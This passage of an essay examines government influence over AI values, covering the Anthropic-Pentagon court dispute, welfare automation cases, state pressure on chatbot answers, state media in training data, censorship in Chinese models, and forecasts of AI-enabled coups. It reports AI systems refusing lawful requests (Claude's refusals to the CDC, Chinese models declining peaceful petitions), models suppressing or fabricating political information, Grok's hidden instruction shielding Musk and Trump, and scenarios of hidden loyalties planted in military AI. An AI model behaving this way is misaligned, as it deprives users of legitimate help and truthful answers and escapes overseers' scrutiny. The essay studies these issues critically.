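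Two incidents supported the Pentagon's fears. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation overseas. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

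Neither incident is evidence of sabotage, but the Pentagon still has reason to worry. A commander wants to know before an operation whether the software will do what he asks, and a supplier that asks questions afterwards makes that harder to know. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other contractors' products. The government argued that ending its own contract would have left Claude in those products. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules for barring contractors already dealt with it.

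### How deference entered

American judges have long hesitated to overrule the executive on military matters, because they have no intelligence service and a wrong guess could get people killed. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court wrote that courts should be reluctant to intrude unless Congress has told them to.

The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon at three points, first on timing, when it refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. It did not count any harm to people whom Anthropic's limits might protect, who were not parties to the case.

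The court also deferred to the government on both the law and the facts. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved, and asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. This is more deference than the government would ordinarily get, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in ordinary cases. At the hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and both she and Katsas questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

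Lin agreed that the government deserved deference, but she thought it needed to offer some evidence. The Pentagon had mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. By the summer the government had dropped this claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. When Lin asked whether officials could cancel a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

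Defenders of judicial deference can argue that voters can remove a president who makes bad military decisions, but not a federal judge. This argument relies on voters noticing and caring about those decisions, and they seldom base their votes on how an army uses software. The government may go unrestrained if judges leave oversight to voters while voters assume that judges are watching.

### What a supplier can still refuse

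Under both rulings, the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose limits it dislikes. Neither requires Anthropic to remove those limits, and since Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, no court has said whether he could have forced it to. The courts disagree about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Lin ruled that it may not use the refusal as an excuse to punish criticism, while the D.C. Circuit ruled that it may formally declare the supplier a national security risk. Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

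The courts restrained the government considerably. Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the order to companies, and the Associated Press notes that the later ruling applies only to work for the Pentagon. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to enforce the designation broadly. The damage to Anthropic's business also looks smaller than the company feared. The D.C. Circuit majority noted reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion.

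But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once". In an earlier example, a court with a 0.7 chance of blocking a self-serving act reduced the government's expected gain from 10 to 3, which was less than the 4 it expected to lose. Suppose the government can get the same gain under either of two statutes, and a different court reviews each. If the courts decide independently, they will both block the act only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The government's expected gain then rises to 5.1, which is more than the 4 it expects to lose.

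On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had extended a law against hostile foreigners to nearly every contractor, excused Hegseth for skipping the statute's notice requirements, departed from the court's earlier due process decisions, and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

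The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the ruling defines a power over every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, but party does not fully explain how the judges vote. Trump nominated both judges in the panel's majority, and a Republican president also nominated the dissenter.

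### What Congress left undecided

The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" is less modest than it sounds, because it leaves the limits to the law, and Congress had decided very little about the two uses that Anthropic refused.

When the dispute began, no federal statute banned fully autonomous weapons. The main rule was a Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not prohibit such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress had asked for annual reports on the weapons and for notice of changes to the directive. It had also declared in the defence act for 2025 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

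The law on surveillance is stricter but has a large gap. Agencies generally need a warrant or a special court's approval to tap an American's phone, but they can buy location records from data brokers without either. Before AI, somebody had to read those records, which limited how many people an agency could follow. In April 2024 the House passed a bill, by 219 votes to 199, to require a court order for such purchases. The Biden administration opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. Presidents of both parties have wanted to keep powers like this, so voters could not have restored the warrant requirement simply by changing the party in office.

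Congress wrote the two supply chain statutes and the Defense Production Act, all of which Hegseth could use to threaten Anthropic, but it had passed few laws that limited what he could do with Claude.

Congress had also given itself a role in supervising these powers. Before using the 2010 statute, the secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. In March, Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. Lin counted this against him in August. The committees could have demanded an explanation in March, but members of the president's party chaired all of them.

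### Parties do the checking

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that Madison's plan for rival branches failed soon after it took effect, because political parties tied politicians' ambitions to their party instead of their branch. A senator's career depends on her party's reputation, which depends heavily on the president's success, and voters don't reward her for protecting the Senate's role.

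The strength of the checks varies with election results. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress tends to help the president. When control is divided, the majority in Congress has good reason to investigate the president. Levinson and Pildes conclude that the American system switches between two kinds of government under one constitution. They suggest giving the opposition powers so that oversight does not depend on who won the last election.

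Evidence is mixed on whether Congress restrains a president more under divided government. The political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that, since the Second World War, Congress had passed major laws and held prominent investigations about as often under unified government as under divided government. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz later found that divided government brought more and longer investigations. The period Mayhew studied also included many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, who crossed party lines more easily than their successors do.

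V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. Its index of legislative constraints reflects whether a legislature questions officials, investigates them and gives opposition parties a real part in oversight. V-Dem's 2026 report found that the American score fell by about a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress that year, as Levinson and Pildes's theory would require. But they controlled all three in 2017 too, when there was no comparable fall, so unified control can't be the only cause. The ratings are also judgements, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have warned that experts may grow more pessimistic when the news is full of stories about democratic decline.

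The theory will face a test in January 2027, when the Democrats who won the midterms take over the committees. They can subpoena Michael's drafts and ask Hegseth which milder measures he considered. In terms of the restraint condition, this raises the chance of detection but does much less to block the president. He can veto a bill that limits military AI, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats also hope to run the Pentagon in 2029 and may not want to write strict limits for themselves.

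### An accord with no statute behind it

A president can avoid Congress by asking companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement.

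The accord is voluntary and no statute backs it, so a company can legally break its promise. The overseer's requests have no legal force either, but a company that has just watched the government blacklist a competitor may treat them as orders, and no statute limits what he may ask for.

Such requests are difficult to challenge in court. The main statute for reviewing executive decisions covers final actions by agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency. An official's informal announcement can count as a final agency action. Lin treated Hegseth's post on X as a reviewable order because its requirements for companies took effect immediately. A private phone call would leave a court with much less to review.

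A company threatened by an official could sue, citing *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce businesses into suppressing other people's speech. But most companies would rather keep the government's goodwill. Users would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the court ruled that people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts could not sue, because they could not trace their injuries to that pressure. Someone whose chatbot became more polite about the president would have the same difficulty, and might never notice the change.

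### Two welfare systems in court

Courts abroad have dealt with cases in which the state itself ran the automated system. The Netherlands used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined data such as work, debt, housing and benefits records, and flagged people for investigation. SyRI was separate from the system in the childcare benefits scandal. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014, and officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

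Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state in 2018 over SyRI, its system for detecting possible fraud. The government refused to reveal how SyRI calculated risk, partly because fraudsters might adapt. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the state did not appeal. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it intruded on privacy more than necessary.

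Dutch and American judges drew opposite conclusions when one side could not see how a system worked. The court in The Hague counted it against the government that nobody outside could see how SyRI worked, whereas the US government won in Washington partly by saying that it could not see inside a supplier's model. Judges may be right to treat the two cases differently, because the Dutch state chose to keep SyRI secret. But a government could also hide its own model's workings on grounds of national security, and judges who defer on security might accept that.

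Nobody received a refund after the SyRI ruling, because SyRI's flags led to investigations rather than debts. Australian officials running Robodebt created debts by taking a person's yearly income from tax records, dividing it evenly over 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what she had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student claimed benefits for the first half of the year, when she had no income, and then earned A$13,000 from a job. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. The department told people in her position to repay benefits unless they could prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

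The government was warned early that this was unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Officials neither appealed nor changed the system. Decisions at that level were not normally published, so other people with the same kind of debt did not hear about the ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judge without a dispute to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, persisted, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

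The government could therefore delay a general ruling by conceding to one claimant at a time. Lawyers filed a class action in November 2019, the government announced refunds the following May, and the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021. By then the government had admitted claiming A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

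| | SyRI | Robodebt | Orders against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure began | 2014 | 2016 | 27 February 2026 |
| First court outcome against the government | February 2020 | November 2019 | 26 March 2026 |
| Time from start to that outcome | More than five years | About three years | 27 days |
| Remedy | Court set aside the legislation | Refunds, cancelled debts and later compensation | Court blocked the orders, except the designation under the 2018 statute |

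The Dutch remedy was the broadest because the claimants challenged the legislation itself, so one ruling protected everyone. But in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and some private firms pool data to look for crime and fraud.

Anthropic obtained its first order within weeks because it had a famous dispute, billions of dollars at risk and a large law firm. Masterton and Amato had legal aid lawyers, and most people in their position paid without going to court.

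## What happens when the government's stake is in accountability itself?

People could challenge Robodebt in court only after learning that their debts might be unlawful. People now ask chatbots whether a debt is lawful, which party to vote for and how to organise a petition. A government that influences the answers can affect whether citizens find out what it has done and whether they succeed in doing anything about it. AI values also affect how far a state depends on its citizens to carry out its orders. Soldiers and tax inspectors can refuse orders they think are wrong, whereas an AI system doing their job will mostly refuse only what its developer trained it to refuse.

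A government that slants its AI systems to hide its mistakes weakens the check on everything else it does, whereas slanting them to favour a supplier leaves voters and journalists as able as before to discover its other misdeeds. In the first example of the restraint condition, a slant brought the government a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 20, so it held back. Suppose the same government has five other secrets, each with a 0.5 chance of coming out and, if it does, a 0.2 chance of removing the government from an office it values at 100. Its expected loss from these secrets is about 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 50. If slanted chatbots cut the chance of discovery to 0.3, that loss falls to about 30. The reduction of 20 raises the gain from the slant to 30, which exceeds the expected loss of 20, so the government goes ahead.

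### Why incumbents should not control the rules of their own removal

The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that unelected judges should mostly leave choices about values to elected politicians. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) describe him as trying to show that many of the best judicial interventions had protected the process by which people make those choices. On his account, judges should step in when that process breaks down, either because people in power block the channels of political change to stay there, or because a majority's representatives keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility or prejudice.

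Voters can correct most bad laws by electing someone else, but this is harder when the law itself makes officials harder to replace. Elected officials are therefore least trustworthy on such laws, even if they are the best people to decide everything else.

Redistricting is the familiar example, since legislators in many American states draw their own districts. Suppose 50 voters live in five districts of ten, and 24 of them support the party in power. If the party puts six of its supporters in each of four districts and none in the fifth, it wins four of the five seats with 48% of the vote. Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map in August 2025, at President Trump's urging, to win up to five more seats. California's Democrats responded with a map meant to gain five seats themselves, and voters approved it that November. Ely would have wanted judges to police such maps, but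 the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts have no workable standard for deciding when a partisan map goes too far.

In *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, Dorf defends Ely's approach but acknowledges that critics have attacked it incisively. One common objection is that nobody can say whether a political process is fair without relying on the contested values that Ely wanted judges to avoid. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for electoral districts. Anyone can compare a party's share of seats with its share of votes, but people disagree about how critical a neutral answer about the president would be. So a government that orders a chatbot to be neutral may remove a slant or add one.

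A governing party can be right that a chatbot treats it unfairly, but Ely's argument gives a reason for somebody else to judge that complaint. It also gives courts a reason to defer less to official rules about political answers than to, say, a rule about AI in medical devices, though it doesn't make every rule about political answers illegitimate.

### What governments have done about political answers

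Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI", published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, starts from the reasonable premise that officials shouldn't spend public money on biased tools. One of its complaints concerns a real failure by Google, which apologised after its Gemini image generator depicted Black and Asian men as America's founding fathers, according to KIOS's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order also accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models that companies sell privately.

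The order's definition of neutrality is less even-handed. The only example of an ideological dogma in the principle itself is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president's opponents support, and the order includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that label. The Office of Management and Budget left the example out when it restated the principle in its December guidance, which made the rule more even-handed on paper. AI scholars told KIOS there was no proof that any company had deliberately designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers, though some studies had found left-of-centre answers to certain policy questions.

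Agencies have several ways to enforce the principles. Under the order, a vendor must pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract over a violation the vendor failed to fix. Pentagon guidance reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that GSA's checks for "unsolicited ideological content" could be code for excluding whatever officials decide is ideological.

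So far the bigger problem may be selective enforcement. Hickok (2026) notes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors may evaluate their own models and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that includes her organisation complained to the government about Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, citing answers that promoted a "white genocide" conspiracy theory and echoed Holocaust deniers. Agencies kept expanding their use of Grok, which the Pentagon offers on a platform open to more than 3 million people. The administration seems to object to only one kind of bias. But Hickok wrote in March 2026 that officials had not yet imposed the penalties they had threatened, so they may have been slow to enforce the rule against anyone.

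It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political even-handedness in autumn 2025, but companies had already faced complaints about political bias for years.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, targeted individual chatbot answers that same July. His press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, announced formal demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, whose chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bailey called the responses "censorship". He also threatened to accuse the companies of deceptive business practices, although such a ranking is a matter of opinion. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out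 that Jim Jordan, a Republican committee chairman in Congress, was pressing many of the same companies for the opposite reason, that they censored too much.

India's case began in February 2024, two months before a general election, when a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke India's internet rules and its criminal law. On 1 March his ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or "under-tested" AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors protested, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the requirement. By then Google had stopped Gemini from answering Indian voters' questions about the election, though the minister's anger was probably not the only reason,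 since Google had announced similar limits for American elections the previous December.

In July 2025, Turkey went to court over vulgar insults Grok had produced about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, and a judge in Ankara ordered a block on some of its posts. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, with a sentence of up to four years. Grok had also praised Hitler that week, after xAI changed its instructions, and xAI was already removing posts, so we can't credit the Turkish order with whatever changed outside Turkey.

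China's rule is the only one of the five that requires advance approval. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the measures that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release, and 238 services completed the filing in 2024. The internet regulator then checks how models answer sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies had improved their filters for political content.

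| | Legal force | What changed | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and guidance | Binds federal agencies; reaches vendors through contracts | New contract terms; effect on answers unclear | Vendors, through contract disputes or constitutional claims; the order itself gives nobody an enforceable right |
| Missouri's letters | Demand for information, with the threat of a lawsuit | No clear change in answers | The four companies, on free speech grounds |
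| India's advisory | Advice that cited existing law and its penalties | Permission requirement lasted two weeks; Gemini stopped answering election questions | Companies, in court; in practice they protested |
| Turkey's order | Binding court order | Some Grok posts blocked in Turkey | The companies and Turkish users, up to the Constitutional Court |
| China's measures | Binding regulation, with approval before release | Developers filter political content | Companies, in courts under the ruling party |

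In the two countries where companies objected loudly and in public, India and the United States, officials narrowed their demands. Courts have also enforced the right to object. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the investigation was probably retaliation for its reporting. Turkey's Constitutional Court ended a ban on Wikipedia in December 2019, but only after more than two and a half years.

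These protections depend heavily on companies being willing to use them. Google could have kept answering Indian voters' questions and fought any prosecution, but it had little commercial reason to, and nobody else could make Gemini answer.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots without ordering a developer to do anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined one way this happens in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies published in *Nature* in 2026. They first searched CulturaX, a huge open collection of web text for training language models, for passages that matched news articles scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases.

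Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text affects a model's answers. They took Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on the state's articles. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers could not repeat the experiment on their models and compared the models' answers in Chinese and English instead. If state text had a similar effect on these models, their Chinese answers should be more favourable to China. Nine people who were not told the purpose compared answers to the same questions in both languages, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

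The last study covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The researchers asked models about each country's government in that language and in English. The local-language answers were more favourable to the government than the English ones in countries where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, and in some countries the local ones were slightly more critical.

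The original tests dated from 2023 and 2024, and Solomon Messing, a co-author, reran them on newer models. On his site, solomonmg, he reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models had also memorised more of the state's phrases.

This supports the case for democratic accountability, because governments that can't control the press don't seem to benefit in this way. But the cross-country result is only a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, including wealth and how much they publish online. The English answers aren't a neutral standard either, since the English-language press has its own views of foreign governments. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect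 the effect is a by-product of training rather than a deliberate campaign, but worry that governments will now try to produce it on purpose.

AI systems that search the web can also pick up state media by citing it. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations that AI systems made to outlets in 16 countries when answering questions in the national language. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. State-controlled media received 16.7% of citations when the questions were in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they were in English. AI systems may cite state outlets more often partly because these outlets seldom charge their readers.

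### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu tried to measure the effect of direct regulation. They asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events that China's censors had suppressed online, people and incidents in human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

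Some of the answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Someone who asks because she doesn't know who Liu was will probably believe that answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

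Differences in technology or in Chinese-language data could explain part of the gap. But Pan and Xu found that the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics and was larger between Chinese and American models than between languages within the same model. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before the 2023 rule took effect. That fits with the rule causing the refusals, but ChatGLM was developed at a university, which may have made it more open anyway. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove what caused the difference.

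In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests came in groups of three that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government, with one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Four recent Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in foreign democracies and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined the Chinese version and directed the user to official channels.

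The same models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people peacefully *in support of* the government. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern in Chinese social media in 2013, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. A crowd threatens a government more than an isolated critic does because it might remove the government, even if it first gathered in support.

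The models are less selective than the censors were, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. To test whether the models could tell criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four labelled criticism correctly 95% of the time. The developers may have decided that refusing too much was safer than refusing too little. Refusing criticism deprives their government of information, because rulers who can't be voted out learn about local corruption and policy failures partly from complaints.

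Comparisons within a model are stronger evidence than comparisons between countries. When Liu and colleagues compared the Chinese models with four American ones on political and non-political harmful requests, the Chinese models refused relatively more of the political ones. But about a quarter of random regroupings of the eight models would produce a gap as large. The study also can't show whether regulation, training data or a company's own caution caused the refusals.

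Counting refusals misses a growing part of the problem, because models can also withhold or slant information without refusing. A user who gets a refusal at least knows there is something to look for elsewhere. The models in that study gave evasive answers 23% of the time in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, and found that its written reasoning often included sensitive material that its final answer left out. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) studies models that describe images, and measures how often they describe a sensitive picture from the state's point of view.

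### Are democracies doing the same?

The study by Liu and colleagues is a useful test of American models because it included requests set in Washington and Atlanta. The American models refused none of the requests set in democracies outside China. They refused 23% of those set in China, perhaps because their developers worry about the safety of Chinese users. On this evidence, Americans who want help with a protest against their own government can get it from the leading American chatbots.

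*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models from several countries refused to answer questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Models from Mistral, a French company, also refused fairly often, but in some of these apparent refusals the model only said it didn't know the person. The researchers found no clear sign that non-Chinese models were more restrictive in their home language.

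Slanted answers are harder to trace to a government. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' judgements of political figures vary with the region they come from and the language of the question. A region affects a model through its training data, the languages it must support and local content rules, and the researchers could not separate these influences. A French chatbot that shares the French government's view of secularism may have picked it up from French newspapers that took that view without being ordered to. For a similar reason, it is hard to decide which outlets in democracies count as state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles so that researchers can measure state media in AI systems, places outlets on a spectrum from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled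 ones such as Russia's RT.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same models before and after the new contract terms, or of the government's version with the public one, though that test would matter most for the American order. Hickok points out that the public can't see what vendors put into their government versions, or the results of any tests agencies run on them. The lack of evidence that democracies slant chatbots in their own favour is therefore only mildly reassuring.

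The clearest known case emerged by luck in February 2025, when users found that Grok had hidden instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owned xAI and was leading the president's cost-cutting drive at the time. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Users could find it because Grok repeated its instructions to anyone who asked. If xAI had trained the same preference into the model, users would have had no written instruction to find.

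### When a state needs its citizens less

Even perfectly informed citizens might lose influence if the government stopped needing them. Rulers have historically needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and people who can refuse to do these things can bargain for something in return.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when this need weakens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money let governments tax people lightly, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. In 2014, Ross and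 Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

There is also direct evidence about AI and protest in *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. The paper matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of unrest. Officials bought more of the technology after protests. In places that had bought more, conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, such as good weather, led to fewer protests than elsewhere. This evidence covers only one country and one technology, and although it shows AI making repression more effective, it doesn't show that AI makes citizens unnecessary.

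The larger claims are forecasts. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human work to run. If AI systems do the work, a state can live off taxes on AI companies, much as an oil state lives off oil revenue, and police its population with machines. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a government that replaces officials with cheaper AI will seem efficient, and competing governments will feel they have to copy it. The paper is an argument about incentives and does not measure how much any state now depends on human work.

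*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route. A coup needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The paper warns that a leader could replace such people with AI systems loyal to him personally, or that someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army then buys. A small group could also get sole access to AI powerful enough to plan and carry out a takeover. These scenarios are also forecasts, because they depend on AI systems that are more capable and more widely used in armed forces than today's. They concern AI values because the outcome depends on whose orders a system obeys and which ones it refuses.

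Retired people in democracies do little paid work and fight no wars, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. So perhaps citizens need only the vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a vote has force only while officials count it honestly and soldiers respect the result, and that AI might take over those jobs. The disagreement is about whether constitutional habits can survive when no one can enforce them by refusing to cooperate. Norway suggests that they can survive large oil revenues, but its government never stopped needing Norwegians to staff its army and courts.

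AI could also make citizens more powerful. A journalist with a good AI assistant could read thousands of procurement contracts in a day, which would make every government with something to hide more likely to be caught. But this works only if the assistant will help her, which depends on who sets its values.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct remedy in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that do whatever their principal wants, including crimes, and argue that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents exercise government power. Davidson and his co-authors want similar rules, along with audits for hidden loyalties. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. An AI system with the same duty could not be swayed by fear or the prospect of promotion, so in that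 respect it might be a better check than a conscript.

An AI that follows the law would be a strong protection against a leader who breaks the law, but a much weaker one against a leader who changes it or has his lawyers reinterpret it. A Chinese chatbot that refuses to help with a petition may be following the law as its developer understands it. A law-following Claude would also have complied with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", and Congress had done little to limit which uses were lawful.

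In the United States, a developer that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders would also face a practical obstacle. The developer would be deciding in advance how the model should interpret the law. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 statute, training a model to refuse its customer's tasks counts as manipulating the model, so the Pentagon could try to treat even this safeguard as a supply chain risk.

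## What follows if most people live under governments they cannot vote out?

Elections, courts and legislatures can restrain a government only in countries that have them. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem project's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), reports that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies and 26% in democracies at the end of 2025. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, a group that excluded the United States for the first time in more than 50 years. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the case for democratic accountability doesn't apply to the governments of most people who use AI systems.

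### How V-Dem sorts countries

V-Dem's experts rate details of political life, such as how far officials censor the press, and V-Dem combines the ratings into scores. The Regimes of the World classification groups countries into four categories based on these scores.

| Group | What puts a country in it | Countries | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms absent | 35 | 28% |
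| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom and fairness | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% |

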